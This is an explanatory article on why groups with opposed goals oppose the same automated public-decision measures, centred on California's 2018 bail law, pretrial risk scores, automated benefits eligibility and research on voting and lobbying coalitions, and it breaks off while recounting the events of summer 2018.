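# Unlikely coalitions in fights over automated public decisions, from bail algorithms to frontier AI

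## Who decides, what is automated and who has a stake

Public agencies use algorithms to help decide who leaves jail before trial, who receives unemployment pay or food aid, and whom to investigate for benefit fraud. Some are point systems that a clerk could work through by hand, and others use machine learning. Each changes a decision that a judge or caseworker used to make unaided, and people with quite different goals may object. In California, bail companies and civil-liberties groups both opposed a 2018 law that would have replaced money bail with risk scores, and voters rejected it in 2020.

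A strange-bedfellow coalition is a set of groups with opposed goals that support or oppose the same measure, whether or not they campaign together. Knowing how the decisions work, and who gets income, a budget or authority from them, helps explain why such groups take the same side.

### From arrest to release

An arrested person in the United States is legally innocent and may wait months for a trial. Whether they wait at home or in jail depends on rules that differ by state and county. California's rules are a fair guide, and two official accounts describe them. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on fiscal matters, wrote *Proposition 25* (2020) for voters. The Judicial Council of California, which runs the state's courts, wrote *Report to the Legislature* (2026).

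An officer takes the person to the county jail. The sheriff may release them immediately on a signed promise to appear, depending on the charge, their record and any missed court dates. Anyone still held can usually buy release at the price listed on the bail schedule, which each county's trial court adopts. In 2020, the price in Los Angeles was $20,000 for forgery and $250,000 for arson of a home. The Congressional Research Service notes that bail schedules typically base the amount on the charge, without regard to the individual's characteristics.

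A person with $20,000 can deposit it with the court and normally gets it back after appearing as required. Most people who post bail use a bail bond company instead. They pay the company a fee, typically up to 10 percent of the bail in California and 10 to 15 percent across the country according to the R Street Institute's *Navigating Bail Reform in America*. The company, backed by an insurer, promises to pay the court the full amount if the client disappears. The forgery suspect thus pays up to $2,000, which is not refunded even if prosecutors file no charges. From here on, "cash bail" means the money an accused person must post to leave jail before trial, whether directly or through a bail company.

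Those who cannot pay wait for arraignment, the first court hearing, which California law generally requires within 48 hours of arrest, excluding Sundays and holidays. The judge can then set bail, keep the person in jail, or release them on their own recognizance (a promise to return), sometimes with conditions such as a GPS monitor. Prosecutors and defense lawyers can argue over the decision, but only a court or its delegate can set bail, as the R Street Institute's *Everything You Need to Know about Bail and Pretrial Release* explains. A person who cannot raise the bail amount generally stays in jail.

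Preventive detention has a similar effect. A judge finds the accused too risky to release and holds them with no option to pay. A legislature that abolishes cash bail has to decide how much preventive detention to allow in its place, and people who agree about bail can disagree sharply about that. Petis, a policy director at the R Street Institute think tank, counted 33 states besides Hawaii with expanded preventive detention and only three that had eliminated cash bail (2026).

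### What a risk score adds

A pretrial risk assessment tool produces a statistical score that estimates whether an accused person will miss court or be arrested again if released. The most widely used is the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. All 58 of California's trial courts use a pretrial risk assessment tool, and 37 counties use the PSA or are moving to it.

The PSA uses nine facts, which APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists: the person's age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, earlier misdemeanor convictions, earlier felony convictions, earlier violent convictions, an earlier sentence to incarceration, court dates missed in the past two years, and court dates missed before that. Each fact carries points, which are used to produce three separate results. Four of the facts count toward a 1-to-6 score for missing court, seven toward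 a 1-to-6 score for a new arrest of any kind, and five toward a yes-or-no "violence flag". Age, for example, affects the arrest score but not the missed-court score.

Local officials write a grid, the release conditions matrix, that matches these numbers to conditions of release, so two counties can run the same tool on the same person and make different recommendations. A judge then decides whether to release or detain the person, and the Arnold Foundation's *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* leaflet says the final decision "will always be made by a judge".

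WisContext's *Data-Driven Tools Increasingly Aid Judges In Pretrial Jail Decisions* (2019) gives an example from a May 2018 hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin. A 27-year-old man with three pending misdemeanor cases had spent 11 days in jail. The PSA scored him 3 out of 6 for a new arrest and 4 out of 6 for missing court, with no violence flag, and the recommendation was release on a signature. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash. The court commissioner called it "a close call" and followed the recommendation.

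It is harder to say how much scores influence judges in general. Jorgensen and Smith (2021), in *The Current State of Bail Reform in the United States*, cite a 2010 pilot in Jefferson County, Colorado, where all the judges had access to the assessment results, but some released a high proportion of people without upfront payment while others kept setting many secured bonds. Some designs also don't leave the whole decision to a judge. Under the law that California's voters rejected, assessment staff would generally have had to release people scored as low-risk.

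Critics dispute the tools' accuracy and racial fairness, and they also object to what the tools predict. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) points out that the legal concerns at a bail hearing are flight and violence, whereas a score may forecast any missed appointment, including those caused by lack of transport or confusion about the time. The Wisconsin man later missed a hearing because he thought it was in the afternoon, but he arrived the same day.

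Abebe and her coauthors also note that legislators often word a law vaguely because no majority could agree on anything more specific. Software can't be vague in this way, because someone has to choose which outcome to predict and how much risk counts as high. Those choices give opponents something definite to attack. They also make a technical tool easier to politicize, that is, to move from administrators' control into open dispute among elected politicians.

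### Caseworkers and automated eligibility systems

Benefits decisions, like bail decisions, traditionally depend on one official's judgment. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for unemployment insurance. A claimant tells the state agency why the job ended. An adjudicator checks whether the claimant earned enough in the relevant period and lost the job through no fault of their own. The former employer gets a notice and may dispute the claimant's account, in which case the adjudicator asks one or both sides for more facts, sometimes for weeks. Either side can appeal to an administrative law judge. For SNAP, the federal food aid program, an eligibility worker must also interview the applicant and check documents on residence and income.

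An automated eligibility system is software that decides or strongly influences who gets a public benefit, how much they get, or whom the agency accuses of fraud. It can be simple. The National Health Law Program's *Principles for Fairer, More Responsive Automated Decision-Making Systems* uses a similar term for both machine learning that flags suspect applications and simple protocols that compare a file with the eligibility criteria.

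The division of labor between software and staff varies by task. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo to state agencies, describes bots in Illinois and Georgia. The Illinois bot processes a household's periodic report without human help if nothing has changed, and creates a task for a worker if something has. The Georgia bot fills in certain renewal applications and flags mismatches, but a worker has to approve the renewal. States need federal approval before they use AI in the program. These limits rest on a statute that, according to earlier guidance from the Food and Nutrition Service, reserves certification interviews and final eligibility decisions for "merit system personnel", civil servants hired under merit rules. The position in unemployment insurance is less clear. Ho and colleagues found a 2021 Labor Department letter that leaves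 eligibility determinations to merit staff, and a 2012 department handbook that acknowledges that some states' systems issue some determinations with no adjudicator involved.

A faulty rule in software can also affect more people than a caseworker's mistake, which is limited to that caseworker's files and can be corrected on appeal. The software applies the rule to every similar file, and a claimant who wins an appeal leaves it in place for everyone else, according to a Tech Policy Press article on home care. It can also be harder to get an explanation of an automated decision. Kevin De Liban, who sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set home-care hours, recalls in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for more than a year and a half the state had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked.

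Still, the human process against which automated systems are judged is itself error-prone. Ho and colleagues cite federal measurements showing that 45 percent of SNAP denials in 2023 were inaccurate or procedurally wrong. Agencies are also short of staff, and stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks in Medicaid and SNAP will add to their workload in 2027. People can therefore oppose a particular automated system without defending the caseworkers' record.

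### What each side stands to gain or lose

Bail companies have the clearest interest. They are an incumbent industry, meaning businesses or professions whose income depends on the arrangement a measure would change. In 2018 California's bail industry, with about 2,500 licensed agents and some 20 insurers, issued about $6 billion in bonds and collected about $560 million in fees, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. The companies rarely have to pay out, partly because they owe no bail if the client is back in custody within 180 days. Ending cash bail would end their business, so they oppose abolition whether or not an algorithm replaces it. "You don't eliminate an industry and expect those people to go down quietly," a lobbyist for the state's bail agents said in remarks that IVN reproduced.

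Civil-liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) have no revenue at risk. Many of them want to end cash bail but fear that a biased score will replace it and be trusted as scientific. Groups that mainly want fewer people jailed have split over the tools. Some accept a flawed score as better than what judges do now, but in July 2018 nearly 120 criminal-justice organizations signed a statement against pretrial risk assessment.

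A risk score gives judges information and some cover, but they give up some discretion in return. Nicholas McNamara, a Dane County judge, told WisContext about a man he had released because the man was too poor to post bail. Eight hours later, the man stabbed his brother. McNamara said the public does not want to hear a judge say "I don't know". Court administrators can gain programs and money. California's 2024 budget gave the Judicial Council $70 million for pretrial services, which county probation departments usually help to run. The state's chief justice had earlier backed replacing money bail with a risk-based system, Courthouse News reported.

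Police and prosecutors stand to lose some control over defendants, because jailed defendants sometimes plead guilty just to get out. But a law that widens preventive detention gives prosecutors a new power. Some prosecutors have also turned against cash bail. Jorgensen and Smith counted at least 16 jurisdictions where prosecutors announced, from 2017 on, that they would stop requesting it for certain crimes.

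The PSA came from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic funder formerly called the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which released it free to any jurisdiction in 2018. The funder has no sales to protect, but it has a policy program and a reputation invested in the tool. It also pays for research in the field, including the article by Ho and colleagues, which matters when weighing the evidence.

Software vendors depend on government contracts, and many treat how their products work as a trade secret. Public-sector unions represent people whose work the software might take over, so they have reason to defend merit-staffing rules. But members with large backlogs may welcome some help.

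AI companies are vendors to government. New Hampshire officials, for example, are working with Google's Gemini to streamline unemployment claims. Some of these companies also build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so new state laws target them. Preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules, could lower costs for companies that face many different state laws. It would also take power away from state legislators of either party.

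### The veto referendum

In some states, a group that loses in the legislature can petition for a veto referendum, a public vote on whether a law already passed may take effect. In California, the law goes on hold as soon as the petition qualifies for the ballot. The bail law, Senate Bill 10, was due to start in October 2019, but a petition led by the bail industry qualified that January. The law then had to wait for the vote on Proposition 25 in November 2020, a delay of 13 months regardless of the result.

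The wording can confuse people because the question is whether to keep the new law. A Yes vote lets the law take effect and a No vote blocks it, so the people who gathered signatures to put the question on the ballot campaign for No.

This procedure suits a blocking coalition, one that agrees on stopping a measure but not on what should replace it. A voter who likes cash bail and a voter who thinks risk scores will jail too many Black defendants can both vote No without accepting the other's alternative. But as the Rose Institute's *Proposition 25* guide explained before the vote, a No result would keep cash bail in place, which only the first voter wanted.

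### Coalition and parallel opposition

All three of California's ACLU affiliates opposed Senate Bill 10, but the director of the Northern California affiliate said that it would not align with bail companies to overturn the law. This is an example of parallel opposition, in which groups oppose the same measure without coordinating, sharing money or endorsing each other. The Southern California affiliate went further and opposed Proposition 25 itself, arguing that the tools were "racially and socioeconomically biased", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California voters to decide whether to end cash bail system* (2020). LAist's *Prop 25 Fails* counted that affiliate and the state NAACP among the bail industry's "unusual bedfellows". The two terms can fit the same groups, since "strange-bedfellow" describes what they want and "parallel" describes how they deal with one another. Neither term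 requires the much closer cooperation of a joint campaign, with common funds and a common message.

Telling these apart takes more than one kind of evidence. Lists of supporters and opponents show who took which position, and campaign-finance filings show who paid, but private coordination may not appear in either. Lobbying data on many bills can show how often opponents take the same side, but seldom why they did so on a particular bill. Theory can suggest possible reasons, which then need to be tested against cases.

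Different kinds of evidence about the tools answer different questions. A randomized trial, like the one Dane County began in 2017, can isolate how a risk score affects releases and arrests in one place. Comparisons between states cover more places, but states often change several bail rules at once, which makes the effects hard to separate. A court ruling settles whether an agency broke the law in a particular case, while a public inquiry can use internal documents and officials' testimony to trace how the system came about. Election returns show exactly how many people voted No, but learning what those voters objected to takes surveys or other evidence.

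## Theories of why opponents join forces, and tests on lobbying data

Voting theory can show how people with opposed aims, like the No voters on California's bail law, form a majority, and why reformers who share a goal may still split over a compromise. The evidence from legislatures and lobbying records mostly concerns how laws pass, so applying it to a campaign to stop one requires some care.

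### Three options and no stable winner

Suppose a state has three options. M keeps money bail, A replaces it with an algorithm and wider preventive detention, and R ends money bail without either. The voters fall into three blocs, with invented sizes:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | M | A | R |
| 44% | A | R | M |
| 16% | R | M | A |

The 40 percent prefer cash bail, but would take the algorithm over ending bail with no replacement. The 44 percent prefer the algorithm, and would rather end bail with no replacement than keep cash bail. The 16 percent most want to end bail with no replacement, but would rather keep cash bail than accept the algorithm. They might reason that a person with a bail amount can at least try to raise the money, while a person in preventive detention has no way to pay for release.

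M beats A by 56 to 44, because the first and last blocs both prefer it. California's No side also won about 56 percent, but the returns don't show how those voters would have ranked three options. A beats R by 84 to 16, but R beats M by 60 to 40, because the 44 percent put cash bail last. The result is a voting cycle, in which a majority can block A, but whichever option is in force, a majority would prefer one of the others.

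The order of voting then determines the result. Suppose the state votes on two options and puts the winner up against the third. If it starts with A and R, it ends up with M. If it starts with M and A, it ends up with R, and if it starts with R and M, it ends up with A. The option that enters last always wins, even though voters' preferences stay the same. A veto referendum puts only the new law and the existing arrangement on the ballot. In the example, voters therefore can't choose R, although 60 percent would vote for it over M.

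The cycle depends on the 16 percent ranking A last. If voters making up more than 6 of those 16 percentage points preferred A to M, A would win the referendum. If the whole 16 percent did, A would beat both M and R, and there would be no cycle.

If the options lie on a line with A halfway between M and R, anyone who likes R best should like A second, because A is closer to R than M is. When everyone's rankings fit along one line, cycles can't occur. But a voter who ranks R, M, A does not see A as a halfway point. Telling this voter that the law is a first step toward abolition is unlikely to help, because they think it leads in the wrong direction.

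### When a reformer should hold out

Suppose a reformer does see A as a halfway point and ranks the options R, A, M. Even when the choice is between A and M, rejecting A can make sense if it preserves a chance of getting R.

Call that chance p, and write u(R), u(A) and u(M) for how much the reformer values each outcome. Accepting the law yields u(A). Rejecting it yields R with probability p and leaves M in place otherwise, which is worth p × u(R) + (1 − p) × u(M) on average. Rejecting is therefore better only if

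p > (u(A) − u(M)) / (u(R) − u(M)).

The top of the fraction is how much better A is than cash bail, and the bottom is how much better R is than cash bail. If the reformer values R at 1, A at 0.4 and M at 0.2, the fraction is 0.2 / 0.8, so holding out is the better choice only if p exceeds 0.25. A reformer who thinks the chance of winning R later is one in ten should accept the algorithm. If A is nearly as good as R, say 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.75 and holding out is rarely the better choice.

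The same formula applies to a voter who ranks R, M, A. This voter values A less than M, so the numerator is negative and the voter should reject A even when p is zero.

Reformers can therefore split for two reasons. Some may think the algorithm is better than cash bail while others think it is worse, or they may rank the options the same way but disagree about the chances of winning R. A poll showing that R has no chance should persuade a hopeful reformer to accept A, but it shouldn't sway someone who ranks A last. That person would accept A only if the law itself changed, for example by limiting detention more tightly.

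Strength of preference also matters. Two groups might both rank R, A, M and put p at 0.3, but if one values A at 0.4, its threshold is 0.25 and it holds out, while if the other values A at 0.5, its threshold is 0.375 and it accepts.

The formula leaves out some things a real organization would consider. R may take years to arrive, and people who can't pay bail stay in jail meanwhile. If the delay halves what R gains over M, the threshold in the first example doubles to 0.5. The formula also treats A as final. If passing A left a 10 percent chance of moving on to R, accepting would be worth 0.46 and p would have to exceed 0.325. The calculation suits a group whose position could change the result. A legislator who is sure that a bill will pass risks very little by voting No in protest.

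Vote totals don't distinguish between these cases. If the 16 percent really ranked R, A, M and voted against A in the hope of getting R later, M would still win by 56 to 44, even though 60 percent of voters preferred A to M.

### Voting alike for opposite reasons

Congress votes on hundreds of measures in each two-year term, so researchers can check how often its most left-wing and most right-wing members vote together. The usual statistical methods for placing legislators on a left-right scale make this hard to see, because they assume that people who vote together have similar views. One widely used set of scores placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a prominent left-wing Democrat, among the most conservative Democrats in the House because she had often voted with Republicans against Democratic bills that she considered too timid.

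Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, used a method that allows for people at opposite ends of the left-right scale giving the same answer. They illustrate it with a survey item on whether the government now enforces immigration law about as strictly as it should. People who agree are probably moderates, but people who disagree may want either more deportations or fewer. For each statement or bill, the method estimates the point on the scale where people are most likely to say yes, and the chance of a yes falls with distance from that point in either direction. The method treats each recorded no as one of two hidden responses, a no from the left or a no from the right. When the point is far out at one end, nearly all the noes come from one side and the results match those of the usual methods.

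They applied it to 846 roll-call votes by 438 members in the House that sat from 2019 to 2021. In one, Republicans opposed a bill to avert a government shutdown because it had no money for a border wall, and some liberal Democrats opposed it because it did not cut border detention enough. Nearly 17 percent of that House's roll calls showed opposition from both ends of the political spectrum. Across both chambers and seven Congresses, the share ranged from about one in ten to one in three.

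People with opposed goals therefore routinely vote together. It is less clear why the more extreme members do so. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery mention two possible explanations but don't try to settle between them. Members may rebel to show voters how committed they are, as Kirkland and Slapin think, or they may be holding out for a better policy later, which is the calculation about p.

Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, come closer to isolating the reformer who rejects A. They define a protest vote as a No from a majority-party member who prefers the bill to the status quo, when at least 90 percent of the party votes Yes. Their model gives each member a separate probability of protesting, so it can distinguish Ocasio-Cortez from Barbara Lee, who is also a very liberal Democrat but seldom protested. It also separates protesters from moderates such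 as Jared Golden. He was the only Democrat to oppose a bill on background checks for gun buyers, and his No fitted his generally conservative record.

Harris Public Policy's *Why Roll Call Votes Don't Always Reveal What Lawmakers Believe* (2026) puts protests at roughly 1 to 3 percent of House votes from 1889 to 2022. (The 17 percent above is a share of roll calls, and a roll call can count even if only a few members on one side rebel.) Fowler and Lewis found that the protests typically did not decide the outcome. They also found no evidence that voters reward protesters, who seem to raise less campaign money than colleagues with similar views. This is some evidence against the idea that members protest to win elections.

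But the 90 percent rule means that Fowler and Lewis mostly detect small revolts. If a fifth of the majority party held out and defeated a bill, their main model would not count any of those votes as protests. They also tried cutoffs from 70 to 95 percent, and their conclusions did not change substantially.

Both studies are about votes against bills, but neither shows that such votes usually stop the bills from passing. Party leaders in Congress can count likely votes beforehand and change a bill or delay it. The people who put a law to a referendum can't rewrite it during the campaign, so a small bloc of holdouts may matter more there.

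### Bootleggers and Baptists

In the examples so far, each side votes independently, but an older theory from economics concerns what each side contributes to the other. The economist Bruce Yandle joined the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, planning to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised to meet industry representatives who wanted to keep costly regulations. He named his explanation, published in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted their legal competitors closed for a day.

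Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) explains more exactly what each group contributes. The Baptists make a moral case in public, and the bootleggers quietly give politicians some of their expected profits. Yandle thinks that lasting regulation of this kind needs both. The two groups also want slightly different things. Baptists might happily ban drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers need people to keep drinking and only want the legal sellers shut. Yandle therefore recommends looking at the details of a rule, such as whether it sets stricter standards for new factories than for existing ones.

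One of his examples is the protection of the northern spotted owl in the Pacific Northwest in the early 1990s. Environmentalists wanted to save the owl's habitat. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but the rules also closed more than five million acres of federal timberland to loggers, and lumber prices rose sharply. Weyerhaeuser's first-quarter earnings were up 81 percent from a year earlier, to $86.6 million.

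Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists is a poor fit for California's bail companies and civil-liberties groups. His two groups both want the Sunday closing law and are satisfied when it passes, whereas the ACLU affiliates did not want the cash bail that survived when California's new law failed. His theory is mainly about how regulation passes and then lasts. He also expected little full-scale deregulation while the two groups "vote together", but in that case too they are defending a rule they both like.

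Another, more general weakness is that the theory fits almost anything. *The weakness of the "bootleggers and Baptists" line* (2013), a blog post by an admirer of the idea, argues that nearly every policy worth discussing is contested, so some people will have money at stake and some will have principles. The author thinks the theory is a good rhetorical tool but a weak analytical one. Yandle wrote in 1999 that once someone explains the theory, bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere". By then he was applying it to corn growers who praised ethanol's effect on global warming ("bootleggers" in "Baptist costumes"), to an oil company that had changed its position on climate policy, and to the European Union. If a group can be a bootlegger, a Baptist, or both at once, it's hard to think of a result that would count against the theory.

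The theory is applied just as loosely to AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, asked the Senate to consider licensing powerful AI systems. Yandle, writing in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, cast Altman as both Baptist and bootlegger, since he was making a moral appeal and might also profit from a sheltered market. The R Street Institute, which favors private governance of AI over regulation, instead cast AI safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepted that many advocates are sincere, but argued that the resulting rules would still favor established firms. That might be true of a particular rule, but finding both kinds of supporter is not enough to show it; one would need to look at who pays to comply and who loses business.

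A more useful version of the theory would predict who does what. *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, published by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, tests one such prediction using campaign funding. Most of the money came from existing liquor stores. Religious organizations sometimes gave money too, but also contributed in other ways. This matches Yandle's division of labor, and the author counts it as confirmation of a tacit coalition, one that needs no explicit deal. This is evidence about who contributed what, but it is harder to tell whether the campaign would have failed without one of the partners.

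### Agreeing on a result without agreeing why

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) that people with incompatible values often decide things together through an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which they agree on what to do without settling which reason for it is right. For example, some people may agree to protect an endangered species because they feel a duty to nature, others because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and others because it might one day yield a medicine.

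Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes several forms of incomplete agreement. People may agree on a broad principle but disagree about cases, as when people who all condemn murder disagree about abortion. They may agree on something in between, such as a ban on racial discrimination by government, while disagreeing about both the deeper theory and its application to affirmative action. Sunstein is most interested in agreement on a particular outcome and a modest rule or reason that explains it. Judges with different philosophies can agree that a 60 mph speed limit is sensible and that a certain driver broke it. He also describes a practical method in which people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more particular.

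A blocking coalition looks like an extreme case of the agreements Sunstein describes, but it settles only one step in a longer dispute. Sunstein's judges agree on who wins, and that ends the case. In the three-option model, the 40 percent and the 16 percent agree only that A should lose. That leaves M, which the 16 percent still want to get rid of, so the coalition may not produce the social stability that Sunstein values in these agreements.

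Sunstein briefly notes that groups with different reasons may face voting cycles, strategic behavior and outcomes that depend on the order of decisions, but he sets these problems aside. That may be reasonable for judges working on one case at a time, but these problems are a large part of the difficulty in bail reform.

Stix and Maas proposed a more constructive use in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). People who work on AI policy have tended to focus on either near-term or long-term problems. The paper suggested that the two communities could cooperate on practical policies without resolving their differences. It noted that such agreements can work under deep scientific uncertainty as well as moral disagreement, which is useful when nobody knows how to get the evidence that would settle the matter. It did not test whether such coalitions succeed.

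### Whether diverse coalitions win

Studies of whether lobbying in coalitions works have had mixed results. *Power to the Partners* (Dwidar 2025) lists four earlier studies that found either no connection or a negative one between coalition lobbying and policy outcomes, and five that found a positive one. The effect is hard to measure partly because groups choose when to join forces. Dwidar cites research by Hojnacki showing that they are more likely to do so when their opponents are strong. If coalitions take on harder fights, a simple comparison of success rates will make them look less effective than they are.

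Several researchers have therefore studied which groups make up a coalition. A legislator who doesn't know how voters will react to a bill can learn something from who supports it. Fifty groups of the same kind show that one interest cares about the bill, while a smaller number of groups that normally disagree may show that it has wide appeal. The groups that normally disagree have probably also had to work harder to stay together.

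Phinney developed this argument in *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a study of the years before the federal welfare reform of 1996. The evidence is qualitative and comes from one major law. Phinney found that advocates for poor people worked with diverse partners, using coalitions to pool different kinds of resources and pass information to legislators. The advocates also chose their partners issue by issue. Much of this work was an attempt to influence a law that was coming anyway, so it falls between blocking a law and passing one. The law passed, and a single case can't show how it would have read without the coalitions.

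Lorenz studied how congressional committees choose the few bills they consider, an early stage of passing a law. The data came from MapLight, a nonprofit that recorded the public positions of about 16,000 organizations on bills in Congress between 2005 and 2018. Committees were more likely to consider bills whose supporters came from a wider range of interests. The number of supporters and their campaign contributions made little difference. This fits the idea that legislators learn something from the diversity of a bill's supporters that they don't learn from the number of them. MapLight tended to choose prominent bills, so the pattern may not hold for obscure ones.

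Junk's 2019 study, summarized in PoliSciData's *Does Coalition Diversity Always Increase Policy Influence?*, covers 50 policy issues in five European countries. Using regression analysis, Junk found that diverse coalitions had higher success rates on issues that attracted a lot of attention, while coalitions of similar groups were more likely to succeed on less prominent ones. A plausible explanation is that dissimilar groups find it hard to cooperate, and that a signal of broad support is worth the effort only when politicians worry about the public's reaction. Junk studied influence on policy in general, so the result does not show whether diversity helps more with stopping a proposal or with passing one.

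If the result carries over to the United States, an algorithm is a poor target for a mixed coalition while only court administrators are dealing with it, and a better target once it becomes a public controversy. Politicization would then both bring in new opponents and make it more useful for them to appear together. This is an inference from European lobbying, though, and Junk did not study referendums.

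Dwidar's own, larger study observed more than 20,000 organizations and 1,700 coalitions over seven years as they advocated for social and economic justice in American national politics. She compared successful and unsuccessful coalitions by membership, money, messages and goals. The most successful brought together groups with different backgrounds and specialties, and had a structure that helped members learn and adapt. Money and timing also mattered, but less. Because her sample consists of groups that speak for disadvantaged people, her findings apply more to the ACLU's side of a bail campaign than to the bail industry's.

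Dwidar focuses mainly on getting policies adopted, but two of her opening examples are about blocking them. In 2018, a strange-bedfellow coalition of environmental justice groups and oil industry associations opposed a change to federal rules on gasoline with 15 percent ethanol and got it rescinded. In 2022, a bipartisan coalition of roughly forty organizations spent over $6 million in Kansas and defeated a constitutional amendment that would have let legislators ban abortion. The Kansas case is procedurally closer to the California vote, but most of the groups seem to have wanted much the same thing. Dwidar uses both cases as illustrations, and because both coalitions succeeded, the cases can't show how often such coalitions fail.

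None of these statistical studies isolates the situation in California, where groups opposed the same law in a public vote without cooperating. The studies' results on diversity depend partly on legislators drawing conclusions from a list of supporters, which voters may never see. The arithmetic of the three-option model holds in a referendum even if no voter knows who else is voting No.

### Lasting alliances and party loyalty

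Unlikely partners need to agree only once to block a measure, but they must stay together longer to get a replacement through a legislature. *Power in a Union* (2023) describes two partnerships that stayed together. In San Francisco in the 1970s, gay activists helped a Teamsters union local revive a failing boycott of Coors beer. In Britain in the 1980s, lesbian and gay activists supported striking miners, whose union had a reputation for hostility to gay people.

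In both cases, the groups faced the same adversary and each was too weak to deal with it alone. Leaders such as Allan Baird of the Teamsters, who approached the activist Harvey Milk, then had to persuade members that they belonged on the same side, and set up organizations and events that kept them in contact. The results outlasted the disputes, as unions began to include sexual orientation in the non-discrimination clauses of their contracts. The researchers chose these case studies because a partnership formed, so other groups may have met the same conditions without joining forces.

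A bail company and a civil-liberties group that oppose the same law share an adversary in a limited sense. They are much less likely to develop a common identity, because reformers will target the company next if the law fails.

American party politics has made even short alliances harder. Jesse Crosson, a political scientist at Purdue University, is writing a book with Lorenz and Xander Furnas about the positions interest groups take in Congress. He described the findings to Grossmann (2025) in the podcast interview *Counterproductive interest group polarization*. From the 1970s into the 1990s, many groups had strong views on their own issue and were willing to trade on others. Since then they have sorted into left and right teams. In the researchers' earlier work, a single left-right scale predicted interest groups' positions even better than it predicted those of members of Congress.

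One way groups sort by party is to take positions outside their own area as a show of loyalty. Crosson and his coauthors find this is most common among groups whose main issue has become closely associated with one party. Groups that work on less partisan issues can apparently donate to a party without taking positions outside their area, but groups that work on highly partisan issues show loyalty through both donations and positions.

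This also changes how to read the earlier results on diversity. If an environmental group, a union and a civil-rights group now routinely endorse one another's bills, a legislator learns little from seeing all three on a list, even though the list looks diverse. A coalition that includes groups from both parties' camps is rarer, and Crosson says it is at least as effective as it used to be, perhaps more so because it is so hard to assemble. These findings concern support and opposition in Congress, mainly the problem of passing legislation. Crosson thinks the divisions between the camps are less clear in state legislatures.

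He also finds that lobbying groups and groups that make campaign donations overlap by only about 14 or 15 percent, so anyone who looks for a coalition in only one kind of record is likely to miss many of its members.

Crosson has heard that groups sometimes work across party lines in secret, and gives the example of the National Rifle Association and Defenders of Wildlife cooperating to preserve land in the West. The NRA would probably not want its members to know. Parallel opposition avoids that problem because groups that act separately have no partner to explain to their members. But it also leaves nobody responsible for negotiating what should happen after the law fails.

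## How California passed and then rejected a bail algorithm law

Several of the reform groups that opposed California's bail law had campaigned for an earlier version of it. State Senator Bob Hertzberg and Assembly member Rob Bonta, both Democrats, wrote Senate Bill 10, which reached the legislature in December 2016 (White, 2020, *California Could End Cash Bail. But is This Alternative Any Better?*). Over the next four years, the bill lost many of its first backers, gained the support of the state's judges, became law, and then failed in a referendum that the bail industry had forced.

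### The joint campaign of 2017

An analysis by the California Senate Committee on Public Safety (2017), written for an April hearing, lists nine organizations that sponsored the bill: the ACLU of California, the state's public defenders' association, the state branch of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), Californians for Safety and Justice, the Western Center on Law & Poverty, the Anti-Recidivism Coalition, the Ella Baker Center for Human Rights, the Essie Justice Group, and Silicon Valley De-Bug, a community group in San Jose. The opponents were bail agents, police associations and an association of deputy district attorneys, so neither side had an unlikely partner yet.

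The bill already relied on a pretrial risk assessment tool. A new pretrial services agency in each county would score most people with it soon after booking and recommend release conditions to a judge. Money bail would remain as a fallback, at an amount the person could pay without substantial hardship.

The bill also limited preventive detention to three situations, all of which the state constitution already allowed: a capital charge, a violent or sexual felony where release would probably lead to great bodily harm, and a felony where the accused had threatened such harm and would probably carry out the threat. The judge could not consider the risk score when deciding whether to detain someone on these grounds, although a good score could still help a person get out.

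Judges disliked these limits. In a letter that June, the Judicial Council of California (2017) agreed with the idea of moving from money bail to risk assessment, but objected to tying detention to the charge. It wanted judges to be able to detain people who, "whatever their current charge, score in the highest risk levels". It also objected that judges would have to give reasons for departing from the agency's recommendations, and that only one existing tool, the PSA, seemed to meet the bill's requirements. In October 2017, a working group appointed by the chief justice recommended replacing money bail with risk assessment and expanding preventive detention.

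The reformers and the judges both accepted a bill that included an algorithm, but they disagreed about how many people a judge should be able to jail and whether the algorithm should help decide that.

### Four weeks in the summer of 2018

On July 30, 2018, while the bill was waiting in an Assembly committee, civil rights and community groups published a joint statement on the tools, announced in The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' press release *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns*. The signers mainly argued that courts should not use risk assessment in pretrial decisions at all. *Civil Rights Groups Call for Reforms on Use of Algorithms*, an article reposted by the Rosenberg Foundation, summarizes the conditions they set for places that used it anyway. For example, a tool should never recommend detention, and nobody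 should be detained without an individual hearing where the defense can argue back. Independent experts should validate the tool, and defense lawyers should be able to challenge it.

Three of the bill's sponsors had signed the statement: the ACLU of California, the Ella Baker Center and Silicon Valley De-Bug. Natasha Minsker of the ACLU of California nevertheless said that Senate Bill 10 "is consistent with this call and includes the policy reforms identified". This was fair to the second half of the statement, since the version then before the Assembly required tools to be equally accurate across racial groups and to be tested for bias, but it was harder to reconcile with the first half. Signers could read the statement as rejecting the tools or as setting terms for accepting them, and the ACLU of California still read it as setting terms.

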